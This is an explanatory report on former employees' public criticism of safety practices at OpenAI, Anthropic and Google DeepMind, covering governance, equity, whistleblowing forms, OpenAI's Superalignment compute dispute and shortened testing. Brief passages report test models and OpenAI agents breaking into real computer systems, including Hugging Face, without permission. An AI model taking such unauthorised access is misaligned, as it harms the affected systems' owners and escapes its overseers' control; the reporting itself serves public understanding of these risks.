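# Former Employees' Public Criticism of Safety and Trustworthiness at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

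## The three companies and the people who left them

Since 2024, a number of former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have publicly criticised the companies, most often over how they handle the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Their accusations include neglect of safety work, broken promises and dishonesty, and the companies dispute many of them. All three are frontier labs, meaning they develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google DeepMind makes Gemini.

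### What the critics mean by safety

Much of the worry starts from alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably do what its developers and users intend. Developers train a modern model on enormous amounts of text, then adjust it by rewarding the answers they like, rather than writing out its behaviour as rules. They have limited means of checking what it learned. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). That summer OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that models under test had got into real computer systems without permission.

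A company can usually fix a chatbot after it misbehaves, but it might not be able to fix a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task, because the people overseeing the system would be less capable than it is. Researchers disagree about how near superintelligence is. According to CNN, some think it has already arrived and others think it never will. They also disagree about the danger. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent put a 5 per cent chance on AI causing human extinction or something comparably severe, and 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that several prominent scientists, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, considered such fears overblown.

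Recursive self-improvement means AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. If each generation speeds up work on the next, there is less time to test each one. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called a race towards recursive self-improvement risky and favoured both voluntary slowing and binding rules. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic nonetheless hope stronger models will help work out how to make later ones safe.

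Each company has also published a safety framework, a set of rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs at a given level of capability. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. For example, if tests show that a model can give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon, the company commits to putting stated protections in place before releasing it. The companies write these documents themselves and can amend them, which is why critics often argue about what a company promised in an earlier version.

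### OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The company defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. In 2019, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it set up a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, to pay for larger-scale research. Investors' returns were capped at 100 times their original stake, and any profit above that would have gone to the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

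OpenAI removed the ceiling in October 2025, when it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profit. The nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and replace every director and received 26 per cent of the shares, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and staff, former staff and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor (2025), wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the arrangement kept the mission at the centre of the company.

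How much the Foundation's control matters depends on whether it would ever overrule the company, and at first the two had the same directors except for Zico Kolter, who sat only on the Foundation's board. Kolter is a computer scientist who chairs the committee overseeing safety and security across the whole organisation. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), a memorandum that set conditions for the restructuring, provides a stronger protection. It requires the company's board to consider only the mission on safety and security questions, and not shareholders' financial interests.

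That rule depends heavily on the wording of the mission, which does not mention safety. The management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim argued in Fortune (2026) that the omission would make it hard to hold either board accountable for safety. OpenAI says it changed the wording to serve the same goal, and it still describes safety as part of its task. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* that the company filed confidential papers in June 2026 towards selling shares to the public. By September, its timetable had slipped towards 2027.

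### Anthropic

Anthropic itself began with a departure from OpenAI that was at least partly over safety. Dario Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 with a few colleagues, and in 2021 he, his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI employees founded the new company (seven founders in all, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*). According to CNN, the founders were worried about OpenAI's safety protocols and argued that their own approach was more responsible. Anthropic has since maintained that useful safety research depends on building frontier models, and that commercial success pays for them. Its critics mainly object to pursuing safety this way.

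Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The company found that legal form insufficient because directors may take the public's interests into account, but only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. To give others a say, it created a trust with five trustees who have no financial interest in the company, and described it in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust holds a special share that lets it elect a majority of the board. In October 2026 four of the five seats were filled. The chair was Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and another trustee was Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve.

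As Anthropic described the trust in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. The seven founders control the vote on almost everything other than the trust's own board seats, because they jointly own a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, found this in the company's October filing to go public. Because the trust controls the board, Anthropic is also exempt from some of the stock exchange's rules on independent committees. The company used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on its nominations and governance committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

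Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, in what CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called the largest public offering in history. That day, in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Dario Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and that it "will not bend to either business or political pressure". Outside shareholders have little power either to hold the founders to that promise or to make the company put profit first.

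### Google DeepMind

No body like the trust or the Foundation oversees Google DeepMind. Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014 and promised that the lab's technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes. The lab had considerable independence for years, but in 2021 Google rejected its leaders' request for more, as Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts* recounts. Google merged the lab with Google Brain, its other main AI group, in 2023. Google DeepMind is now a division of Google, which is owned by Alphabet, an ordinary listed corporation.

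Google DeepMind's researchers build the models, and Google's cloud business sells them to customers that include governments and militaries. In 2024 TIME described a growing dispute between the two over these sales. According to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*, Google says it reviews public-sector contracts against its AI Principles, which call for human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. Until 2025 the principles also ruled out work on weapons.

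### Pay in shares

Staff at all three companies receive part of their pay as equity, meaning shares or rights to shares. A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed in advance, so it gains value as the company does. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share once certain conditions are met. Employees normally earn their equity in instalments over several years of work, a process called vesting. Those who leave keep the equity that has vested and lose the rest.

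Anthropic's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion on 30 September 2026, of which about $73 billion had vested, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. The average option let its holder buy a share for $2.91, so it was worth about $80 before tax when the company sold shares to the public at $83 in November. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees by then, and its filing does not show how the gains are divided among them.

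A person who resigns in protest may give up a fortune in unvested equity, which is some evidence of sincerity. Vested equity can give a company a hold over people who have already left. Shares in a private company are hard to sell unless the company arranges a sale. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that Anthropic did so in April 2026, when selected shareholders, including current and former employees, sold about $4.66 billion of stock. A former employee who fears losing vested shares, or a place in the next sale, has a strong reason to keep quiet. That fear was central to the May 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. Google's staff are freer, since they can sell Alphabet shares on the open market.

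### The public criticisms, 2024 to 2026

- April 2024: Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, quit OpenAI; he went on to call the race to build AGI "reckless".
- May 2024: Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, resigned, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".
- May 2024: Nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees signed an internal letter against military contracts, which TIME made public in August.
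- June 2024: Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter asking for the freedom to raise concerns publicly.
- August 2024: Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, told a California legislator that OpenAI's objections to his AI safety bill did "not seem in good faith".
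- April 2025: Twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal court to hear their case against ending the nonprofit's control of the company.
- October 2025: Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI's safety staff, wrote in the *New York Times* that the company should prove its claims about protecting users' mental health.
- February 2026: Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic with a letter about "pressures to set aside what matters most", and Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT, both covered in Tech Brew's *One exit after another*.
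- April 2026: Roughly 600 Google employees petitioned against classified military work, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*.
- June 2026: Alex Turner resigned from Google DeepMind; writing as turntrout, in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he accused it of breaking its founding promise on military use.
- July 2026: More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development.
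- September 2026: Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI, where he had also worked, was acting responsibly.
- October 2026: Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori left Google DeepMind over its contracts with the US military.
- November 2026: More than two dozen sources described to Axios a split inside Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to go on developing the most advanced models, as Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* relates.

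Until 2026, most of the critics focused on OpenAI. Nolan observed in September of that year that Anthropic, which has long presented itself as the lab most concerned with safety, had largely escaped such criticism. The focus widened with Coxon's criticism of Anthropic, which two current employees publicly supported on several points, and with a series of resignations at Google DeepMind. The newer criticisms are about as serious as the earlier ones but concern different issues. Coxon said that Anthropic's staff understand the danger and race ahead anyway. The dispute at Google DeepMind is over military use, and whether the company can see or limit what a customer does with its models on classified networks.

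Reliable figures on departures are scarce. The best known comes from Kokotajlo, who told Goldman in August 2024 that about 16 of the roughly 30 OpenAI staff who had worked on the safety of future AGI remained. This was his own count, made four months after he left. In the reply Goldman printed, OpenAI defended its safety record but gave no number. Some of the researchers who stayed had moved to other teams where they could continue similar projects.

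Most people who leave these companies say nothing critical in public. Goldman lists ten departures from OpenAI besides Kokotajlo's and reports a public complaint from only one, Leike. Kokotajlo could not speak to the reasons for all of them, and people often leave technology companies for better offers or different work. But their silence is weak evidence that they were content. Some current and former Google employees told the BBC that speaking openly about the company's military work could put their careers at risk.

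## Forms of insider criticism, and which of them count as whistleblowing

Insider criticism is any public criticism of a company by someone who works or worked there, from a farewell note on X to testimony before a legislature. Insiders are whistleblowers only if they disclose specific wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it. The difference matters because the word "whistleblower" suggests that the speaker has evidence of something hidden, which several of the best-known critics of the AI companies never claimed to have.

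### What makes a disclosure whistleblowing

Most scholars start from a definition in Janet Near and Marcia Miceli's *Organizational Dissidence* (1985). It defines whistleblowers as current or former members of an organisation who disclose illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under their employer's control to people or bodies that may be able to do something about them. Adding "danger" to that list suits AI companies better, because a developer could create a serious hazard without breaking any law. American law already protects federal employees who reveal a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, as well as those who reveal illegality.

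"Specific" is the hardest part of the definition to satisfy. An investigator needs something to look into, such as a test that staff skipped, a contract, a document or a decision made on a certain date. A general sense that a company has gone wrong, however sincere, is not enough.

The recipient can be a manager, a board, a regulator, a legislator or a court. Journalists also count because publicity can force a company or a government to respond. So an employee who raises a concern only with a manager may be a whistleblower even if the public never hears of it. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a reporter who has worked extensively with such sources writes that almost all of them had tried an official channel before approaching the press. The public record therefore leans towards cases where the internal route failed.

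A person can be a whistleblower even if they are wrong or have bad motives. Near and Miceli modelled the choices of people who believe they have evidence of wrongdoing, and the first example in their article is a disgruntled employee who goes to the press. Companies sometimes respond to an accusation by calling the source merely disgruntled, as Transformer notes. The source's resentment may be a reason to doubt the accusation, but it does not affect whether they blew the whistle.

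Someone can meet Near and Miceli's definition of whistleblowing and still have no legal defence against dismissal. A disclosure is protected only when the law forbids the employer to punish the person who made it, and each law differs in which subjects and recipients it covers.

### The forms compared

Insiders at AI companies have mostly used six forms of criticism. The legal risks depend on the country and on what the person has signed. The contracts that matter most are non-disclosure agreements, which bar people from revealing confidential information, and non-disparagement agreements, which bar them from criticising the company, even with true or public facts.

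| Form | What it can reveal | Main legal risk | What a reader can check | Whistleblowing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resignation statement | The author's reasons and view of the company's priorities | Breach of a non-disclosure or non-disparagement agreement | The author's job and dates, plus any events the author names | Only if it describes a specific wrong or danger |
| Open letter | How many insiders share a view, and what they want | Small if the letter contains nothing confidential | The names of those who sign openly | Rarely |
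| Essay or newspaper article | A full argument with examples | Breach of contract, or a defamation claim | Any public documents the author cites | Sometimes |
| Testimony or court filing | Events in detail, sometimes under oath | Prosecution for lying under oath | The text, and the other side's answer | Often |
| Complaint to a regulator | Confidential documents and names | Usually smaller, because many laws protect this route | Almost nothing until the regulator acts or the complaint becomes public | Usually |
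| Anonymous leak | Internal documents and decisions | Dismissal or a lawsuit if the company finds the source | The reporter's description of the sources, and any published documents | Often |

Forms of criticism that can reveal more new information tend to be harder for outsiders to verify. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, made a criticism that is relatively easy to verify. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) supports its warning about recent incidents with links to METR's investigation of OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and to Anthropic's own assessment of its models' behaviour. These links are not disclosures, because METR and Anthropic had already published the facts. Benton added his own judgement that it was partly luck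 that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as OpenAI's.

An essay need not be hostile to its subject, either. When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, he published a post arguing that no frontier lab was ready for AGI, and he listed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among those who had commented on drafts. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, found no open attack on the company in the post. Brundage complained about incentives across the industry, said he did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute his view of its readiness, and encouraged people to keep working there.

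Open letters show how widely an opinion is held better than they establish facts. The July 2026 letter on pacing AI development is an extreme case. Its signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Fortune (2026), and company leaders who ask the government for help are not exposing their own companies. The 2024 *Right to Warn* letter was more critical of the employers, but it mainly asked for the freedom to disclose information later.

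Testimony can carry more weight because a witness may face questions and can be prosecuted for lying under oath. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which helps insiders find legal and other support, says testimony by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, directly shaped the European Union's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. A court brief, such as the one former OpenAI staff submitted in 2025, mainly makes an argument, although the people submitting it can draw on what they saw.

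A complaint to a regulator reaches an official with the power to demand documents. In the United States, the obvious choice is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors and received a 2024 complaint about OpenAI's staff agreements. The SEC pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects when their original information leads to penalties above $1 million. According to *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Debevoise, these awards fell steeply to $60 million in the SEC's 2025 financial year, and the agency had brought only one AI-related fraud case under its current chair. An insider with a safety concern must also turn it into a financial one, for instance by showing that the company misled investors about its precautions.

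Former employees who criticize a company in a book or article still face contractual risk after publication. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook's former director of public policy, wrote a critical memoir, Meta enforced an arbitration clause in her contract that barred her from promoting it. Transformer describes her on stage in London, staying silent whenever the conversation approached the subject of the company.

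### Mrinank Sharma's letter

Mrinank Sharma had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team since early 2025. The team studied how people might misuse the company's models, among other risks. He left on 9 February 2026 and posted his farewell letter to colleagues on X. It spread far more widely than he had expected. A few days later he reprinted it in *Why I Left Anthropic*, where he also announced a period of silence.

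Much of the letter is thanks. Sharma praised his colleagues' kindness and their willingness to make difficult decisions. He listed the work he was glad to have done, including research on sycophancy (the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users), defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and one of the first safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). He then wrote that the world was "in peril" from a series of interconnected crises, including AI. His only criticism of Anthropic came when he wrote that he had seen how hard it is to let values govern actions in himself, in wider society, and in the organisation, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He hoped to write, and perhaps to take a degree in poetry.

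Sharma did not identify who applied the pressure, what anyone had set aside, or when. Although he was an insider with an audience, he disclosed no particular wrong or danger at the company, so on the public evidence he was not a whistleblower.

In a footnote, Sharma said that he had discussed the pressures in more detail in two internal documents, one about planning for "ambiguous and high-risk worlds" and one about strengthening Anthropic's safety mission through internal transparency and accountability. He wrote that he wanted to share them but that confidentiality agreements prevented it. If he gave those documents to managers and they described a concrete failing, he had already blown the whistle inside the company. The titles sound more like proposals than accusations, but titles are weak evidence of what the documents contain.

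Because the letter was vague, commentators read their own meanings into it. The Decoder thought Sharma was suggesting that Anthropic had drifted from its founding principles, which goes further than what he wrote. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, complained about the lack of specifics and observed that such resignations often advertise the leaver's next venture, but conceded that a poetry degree hardly fitted the pattern. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* mocked the letter as "extreme vagueposting". South First's opinion piece *A coincidence that felt consequential* (2026) came closest to the text, describing a moral resignation that laments without accusing.

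Anthropic told CNN (2026) that it was grateful for Sharma's research, but that he had been neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards. The correction was reasonable, since Eastern Eye's *AI safety chief Mrinank Sharma quits Anthropic to study poetry* and others had given him a grander title than he held. CNN reported no answer from the company to his remark about pressure. Ethan Perez, a safety leader at Anthropic, told the Telegraph that Sharma's work had been "critical" to making Anthropic and other labs safer. Neither Anthropic nor Perez suggested that he was incompetent or embittered. Because his criticism was vague, the company had very little to rebut, which is a disadvantage for the company as well as for the reader.

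### Other disputed cases

Jacob Coxon is a harder case than Sharma because he plainly named a grave danger. When he left Anthropic in September 2026, he posted a warning that AI could kill everyone. The post had more than 115 million views by the time Axios published *Scoop*, which called him a whistleblower in its headline. In the same article, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would force it to cut corners later.

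Coxon warned about the whole industry and its future, and he pointed out that industry leaders had already said publicly that human extinction was possible. He could vouch from experience that people inside the labs meant it. That testimony is useful, but it doesn't identify an act that an investigator could examine, so Axios applied the whistleblowing label loosely.

A serious objection to drawing the line there is that the harms AI researchers fear most have not happened yet, so a definition that requires a violation would exclude the warnings that matter most. Iskander Haykel, an analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly told Transformer that rules protecting people who report breaches of existing law might not easily protect someone who raises an existential concern. But including danger in the definition answers much of this objection. An insider who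 revealed that a company was still using a model that had failed a particular safety test would qualify, even if nobody had suffered harm and no law forbade the model's use. Coxon reported nothing of that kind at Anthropic.

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over a specific decision, to put advertising in ChatGPT. She announced her resignation in a *New York Times* essay two days after Sharma left Anthropic. She argued that people tell the chatbot about their illnesses and relationship troubles, and that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate them in ways nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent. OpenAI was open about the advertising, so readers could confirm the decision for themselves, but the harm was her prediction. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* reports that Altman defended advertising as a way to fund free access.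 In 2024 he had called it a last resort. Hitzig's essay is informed dissent from an open policy. Much of the criticism of Google DeepMind's military work is similar, since staff had publicly petitioned against that work before Alex Turner resigned over it.

Suchir Balaji, a researcher at OpenAI for nearly four years, comes closer to the definition of whistleblowing because he alleged in October 2024 that the company had broken copyright law by training its models on material from the web, though this was not a complaint about safety. Meyer reports that OpenAI defended the training as fair use, an exception to copyright.

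A single person can also use several forms. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in protest at the company's direction, but he later disclosed a specific practice that the public did not know about, the terms OpenAI set for departing staff. Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, addressed his parting criticism to colleagues, and WIRED made it public in December 2025.

### Anonymous reports through journalists

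In March 2026 AIWI published a collection of whistleblowing cases in AI and technology and concluded that anonymous reporting was "far outpacing" public disclosure. It searched for every known case at leading companies, found more than 70, and published 22, of which six had named whistleblowers and 16 had anonymous ones. The named cases go back to 2018. According to AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, the anonymous cases all date from March 2025 to February 2026 and are the safety-related ones among 30 anonymous cases selected from that period. AIWI worked from public material such as news articles and congressional records, and asked the whistleblowers for comments but did not contact the companies.

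The sixteen cases in a year and the six in most of a decade are not directly comparable. AIWI chose which of its 70 cases to publish first, and says that more will follow. It also counts anonymous cases by news story and named cases by person or campaign. One anonymous case involves more than 30 workers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and another involves a single source. Kokotajlo and all the signatories of *Right to Warn* together make one named case. The former OpenAI employees who put their names to the court brief are not listed as a named case.

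Several of the 16 also fit the heading poorly. The entry on OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics relies largely on people who spoke openly, including the nonprofits' leaders and Joshua Achiam, then an OpenAI employee. Another concerns slow progress on data centres, which is a business matter. The only Anthropic entry covers a dispute in which the Pentagon pressed the company to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the six sources included senior Pentagon and administration officials. According to AIWI, some Anthropic engineers were uneasy, but the entry is mainly about the company resisting a customer.

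Seven of the 16 cases on AIWI's list concern OpenAI, one concerns Anthropic and none concerns Google DeepMind, while six concern xAI and two concern Meta. AIWI's summary gives six for OpenAI and five for xAI, which does not match its entries. Only one of the six named cases, the one centered on Kokotajlo, involves any of the three companies covered here. The absence of Google DeepMind is weak evidence that its staff had fewer worries, since the count depends on which stories reporters pursued and AIWI selected.

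Despite these problems, the evidence supports a narrower finding, that through February 2026 much of the detailed information about what happened inside OpenAI came from people who have not been publicly named. Named critics more often gave opinions and reasons for leaving. This may have changed since then, as the resignations of mid-2026 were public.

An anonymous account is more convincing when independent evidence supports it. The clearest example in AIWI's list is a Meta employee who gave Reuters an internal document that allowed chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and revised it, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies. At OpenAI, eight people familiar with safety testing told the Financial Times in 2025 that the company had cut testing time from months to days. According to AIWI, METR, which tested models for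 OpenAI, corroborated their account. Without such support, readers have to rely on the reporter's judgement of who the sources are and what they could have seen.

Anonymity protects a source only partly. In February 2026 The Information, citing one anonymous source, reported that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to the company's internal messages, email and documents. According to AIWI's summary, the team gave this tool news articles based on leaks, and the tool compared their wording with internal material to identify employees who could have seen the information.

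## Safety culture: the charge that products came first at OpenAI

Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that determine whether an organization puts safety first when it conflicts with speed or profit. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that its safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and other former staff have since made similar complaints. The charge is hard to check because a culture can't be leaked the way a document can. The nuclear industry, where the term began, faced the same difficulty and found a partial answer.

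### A term from the nuclear industry

Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in 1986, in a report on the Chernobyl reactor accident. Others used it without agreeing on what it meant, so the advisers defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). They wrote that in an organisation with a safety culture, safety issues receive "the attention warranted by their significance" as an overriding priority. The concept covers both the structure that managers set up and how individuals behave within it.

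The advisers expected everyone in the industry to insist that they already worked this way. They argued that attitudes, though invisible, have visible effects, and they described what to look for. A sound organisation gives safety work enough money, equipment and experienced staff for people to do it without "undue haste or pressure". Its policy puts safety above production and project schedules when they conflict. A large organisation also has independent internal units that monitor safety and report to senior management.

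Withholding resources from safety work, cutting tests short, overruling safety staff for the sake of a product, or breaking up safety teams would therefore count as evidence that a company lacks a safety culture. Any of these can have an innocent explanation. The IAEA's advisers offered their own indicators as questions for self-examination and warned against treating them as a yes/no checklist.

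The comparison with nuclear power is weakest when it comes to judging "significance". Reactor engineers broadly agree on what an accident is and how bad it would be, but AI researchers have no such agreement about superintelligence. Two honest people can therefore disagree about whether the same budget gave safety enough weight, and some of the dispute at OpenAI was of this kind.

### Computing power

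A safety team cannot run large experiments without compute, the capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over those four years.

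OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, though people often describe the pledge as a fifth of all its computing power. If the company had secured 100 units by then, it owed 20 units by July 2027, even if its total had grown to 1,000. OpenAI also promised the compute to the problem rather than to one team, since it expected many teams to contribute. Leike was still pleased with the pledge. "20% of compute is not a small amount", he tweeted, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

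Leike, who was head of alignment and co-led the team, resigned ten months later. He knew first-hand what the team had requested and received. In posts that gave no figures, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) also quotes him as saying that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities. According to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*, he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world for alignment research.

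Four days later, Kahn (2024) came closest to giving figures, in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. Six people familiar with the team's work told him the team never received close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their vested equity. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity in between. The sources said managers routinely refused the team's requests for more. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions.

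Five of the sources said that the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and took him back within days. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, never returned to work, so the team lost the one member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source dated the shortage to the team's first days. A shortage from the start would suggest that OpenAI never planned to give the team the compute it had announced, while one that began with the boardroom fight could be a by-product of office politics.

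It is clearer that OpenAI gave the team too little compute than that it broke the pledge. One source told Kahn that nobody had settled how to count the 20 per cent. It could have meant 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Even with equal yearly shares, the team would have received nothing close to 20 per cent in ten months, so the sources' main finding does not quite prove a breach. But if OpenAI had been spreading out the compute deliberately, it could have shown the team the schedule, and leaving most of the compute until the last year would have made little sense when the team had only four years to solve the problem.

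OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, had already answered Leike on X. They thanked him and wrote that the company's safety work had to keep improving "to match the stakes of each new model". They described an approach of rigorous testing and learning from experience with real systems, which Kahn read as a shift away from theoretical work on future models. On the day Kahn's article appeared, OpenAI (2024) added that its safety work "has always happened across OpenAI".

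On that view, Leike had lost an argument about which kind of safety research was worth funding. That is a legitimate argument for a company to have, and people who care about safety can be on either side of it. However, the Superalignment team also did experiments. In December 2023 it published tests in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, a small-scale version of people trying to control something smarter than themselves. A preference for experiments over theory does not explain why the company would deny the team the compute to run more.

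Sutskever's farewell message was much warmer than Leike's. He said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. His message is weak evidence about how the team was treated, because Kahn's sources said Sutskever had not helped direct the team or had access to its work since the previous November.

### Testing time

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, in the same month that Leike left. According to Meyer, who cites people familiar with the matter, staff had nine days to test its safety. That could be ample for a small update or reckless for a large advance, so the figure alone isn't enough to judge the testing. The April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days is stronger evidence because it describes a change over time.

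When Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter about the AI industry, asked about that report, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company's practices "continue to be really rigorous" and called the description of reduced testing not "very fair". The spokesperson pointed to a revised Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published that day. The reply as printed did not include testing times, which would have been the simplest way to rebut the story.

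The day before, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, although it had committed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publishing such reports for its most advanced models. The company said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. That is a fair reading of the commitment, but it does not apply to Deep Research, a web-searching tool that came out weeks before its safety report. Obsolete noticed that OpenAI called Deep Research a frontier model in that report.

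Shorter testing is not necessarily worse, because OpenAI can automate many of its checks and run them quickly. Its current *Frontier Governance Framework* relies on "scalable evaluations" before release, with human experts and outside testers adding evidence where needed. But a test can only find what the testers manage to draw out of a model. OpenAI accepts this in the framework, which treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model might later do in the world. Testers with less time will generally draw out less, so a lower bound set in days is likely to underestimate the model by more than one set in months.

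By 2026, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had acknowledged that the company's faster pace made safety work harder to coordinate, though he had not confirmed that the company neglected it. He told Wired that OpenAI was training models much faster than before and that release cycles had "come down greatly" as a result, according to Gizmodo.

### Objections from safety staff

Outsiders rarely see managers overrule safety staff, because the arguments happen in meetings. In the most direct report, shortly before his dismissal in 2023, Altman seemed to be trying to get round safety processes to save time. That report is an Atlantic article based on more than 90 interviews, which Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises. Evidence for the years since comes mainly from former employees, who saw different parts of the company.

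Miles Brundage spent more than six years at OpenAI and left as its senior adviser on AGI readiness. He worked on policy, so he was better placed to judge how the company planned than how it tested a particular model. In his farewell essay of October 2024, he argued that because of their incentives, AI companies do not by default give safety "the attention it deserves". A company bears the full burden of caution but gets only part of the benefit, and outsiders cannot easily verify how careful it has been, which rewards cutting corners. He also objected to limits on what he could publish.

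Meyer adds that Brundage's job had shrunk. He had once worked on safety testing methods and present-day policy, but by the end he dealt only with a future AGI. Meyer wondered whether this finally made him leave, but Brundage did not say so. OpenAI responded by praising his plans and offering him money, computing credits and early access to models for his independent work. He hesitated to accept in case it compromised his independence. The offer is some evidence against the idea that OpenAI wanted to silence him, although it would have left him dependent on the company he meant to assess.

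William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, most recently on Superalignment, testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024. He said that for long periods, gaps in OpenAI's internal security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He also testified that the company had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigorous testing and might miss dangerous abilities in later systems.

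The security claim is the most useful of these because Saunders was describing his own access, and OpenAI could have checked the claim. It also meets the definition of whistleblowing. He did not allege that anyone had stolen a model. The day before the hearing, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) said the company was working to further restrict staff access to internal information and to hire more people for round-the-clock security. Those plans are consistent with his account but do not confirm that the particular gaps existed.

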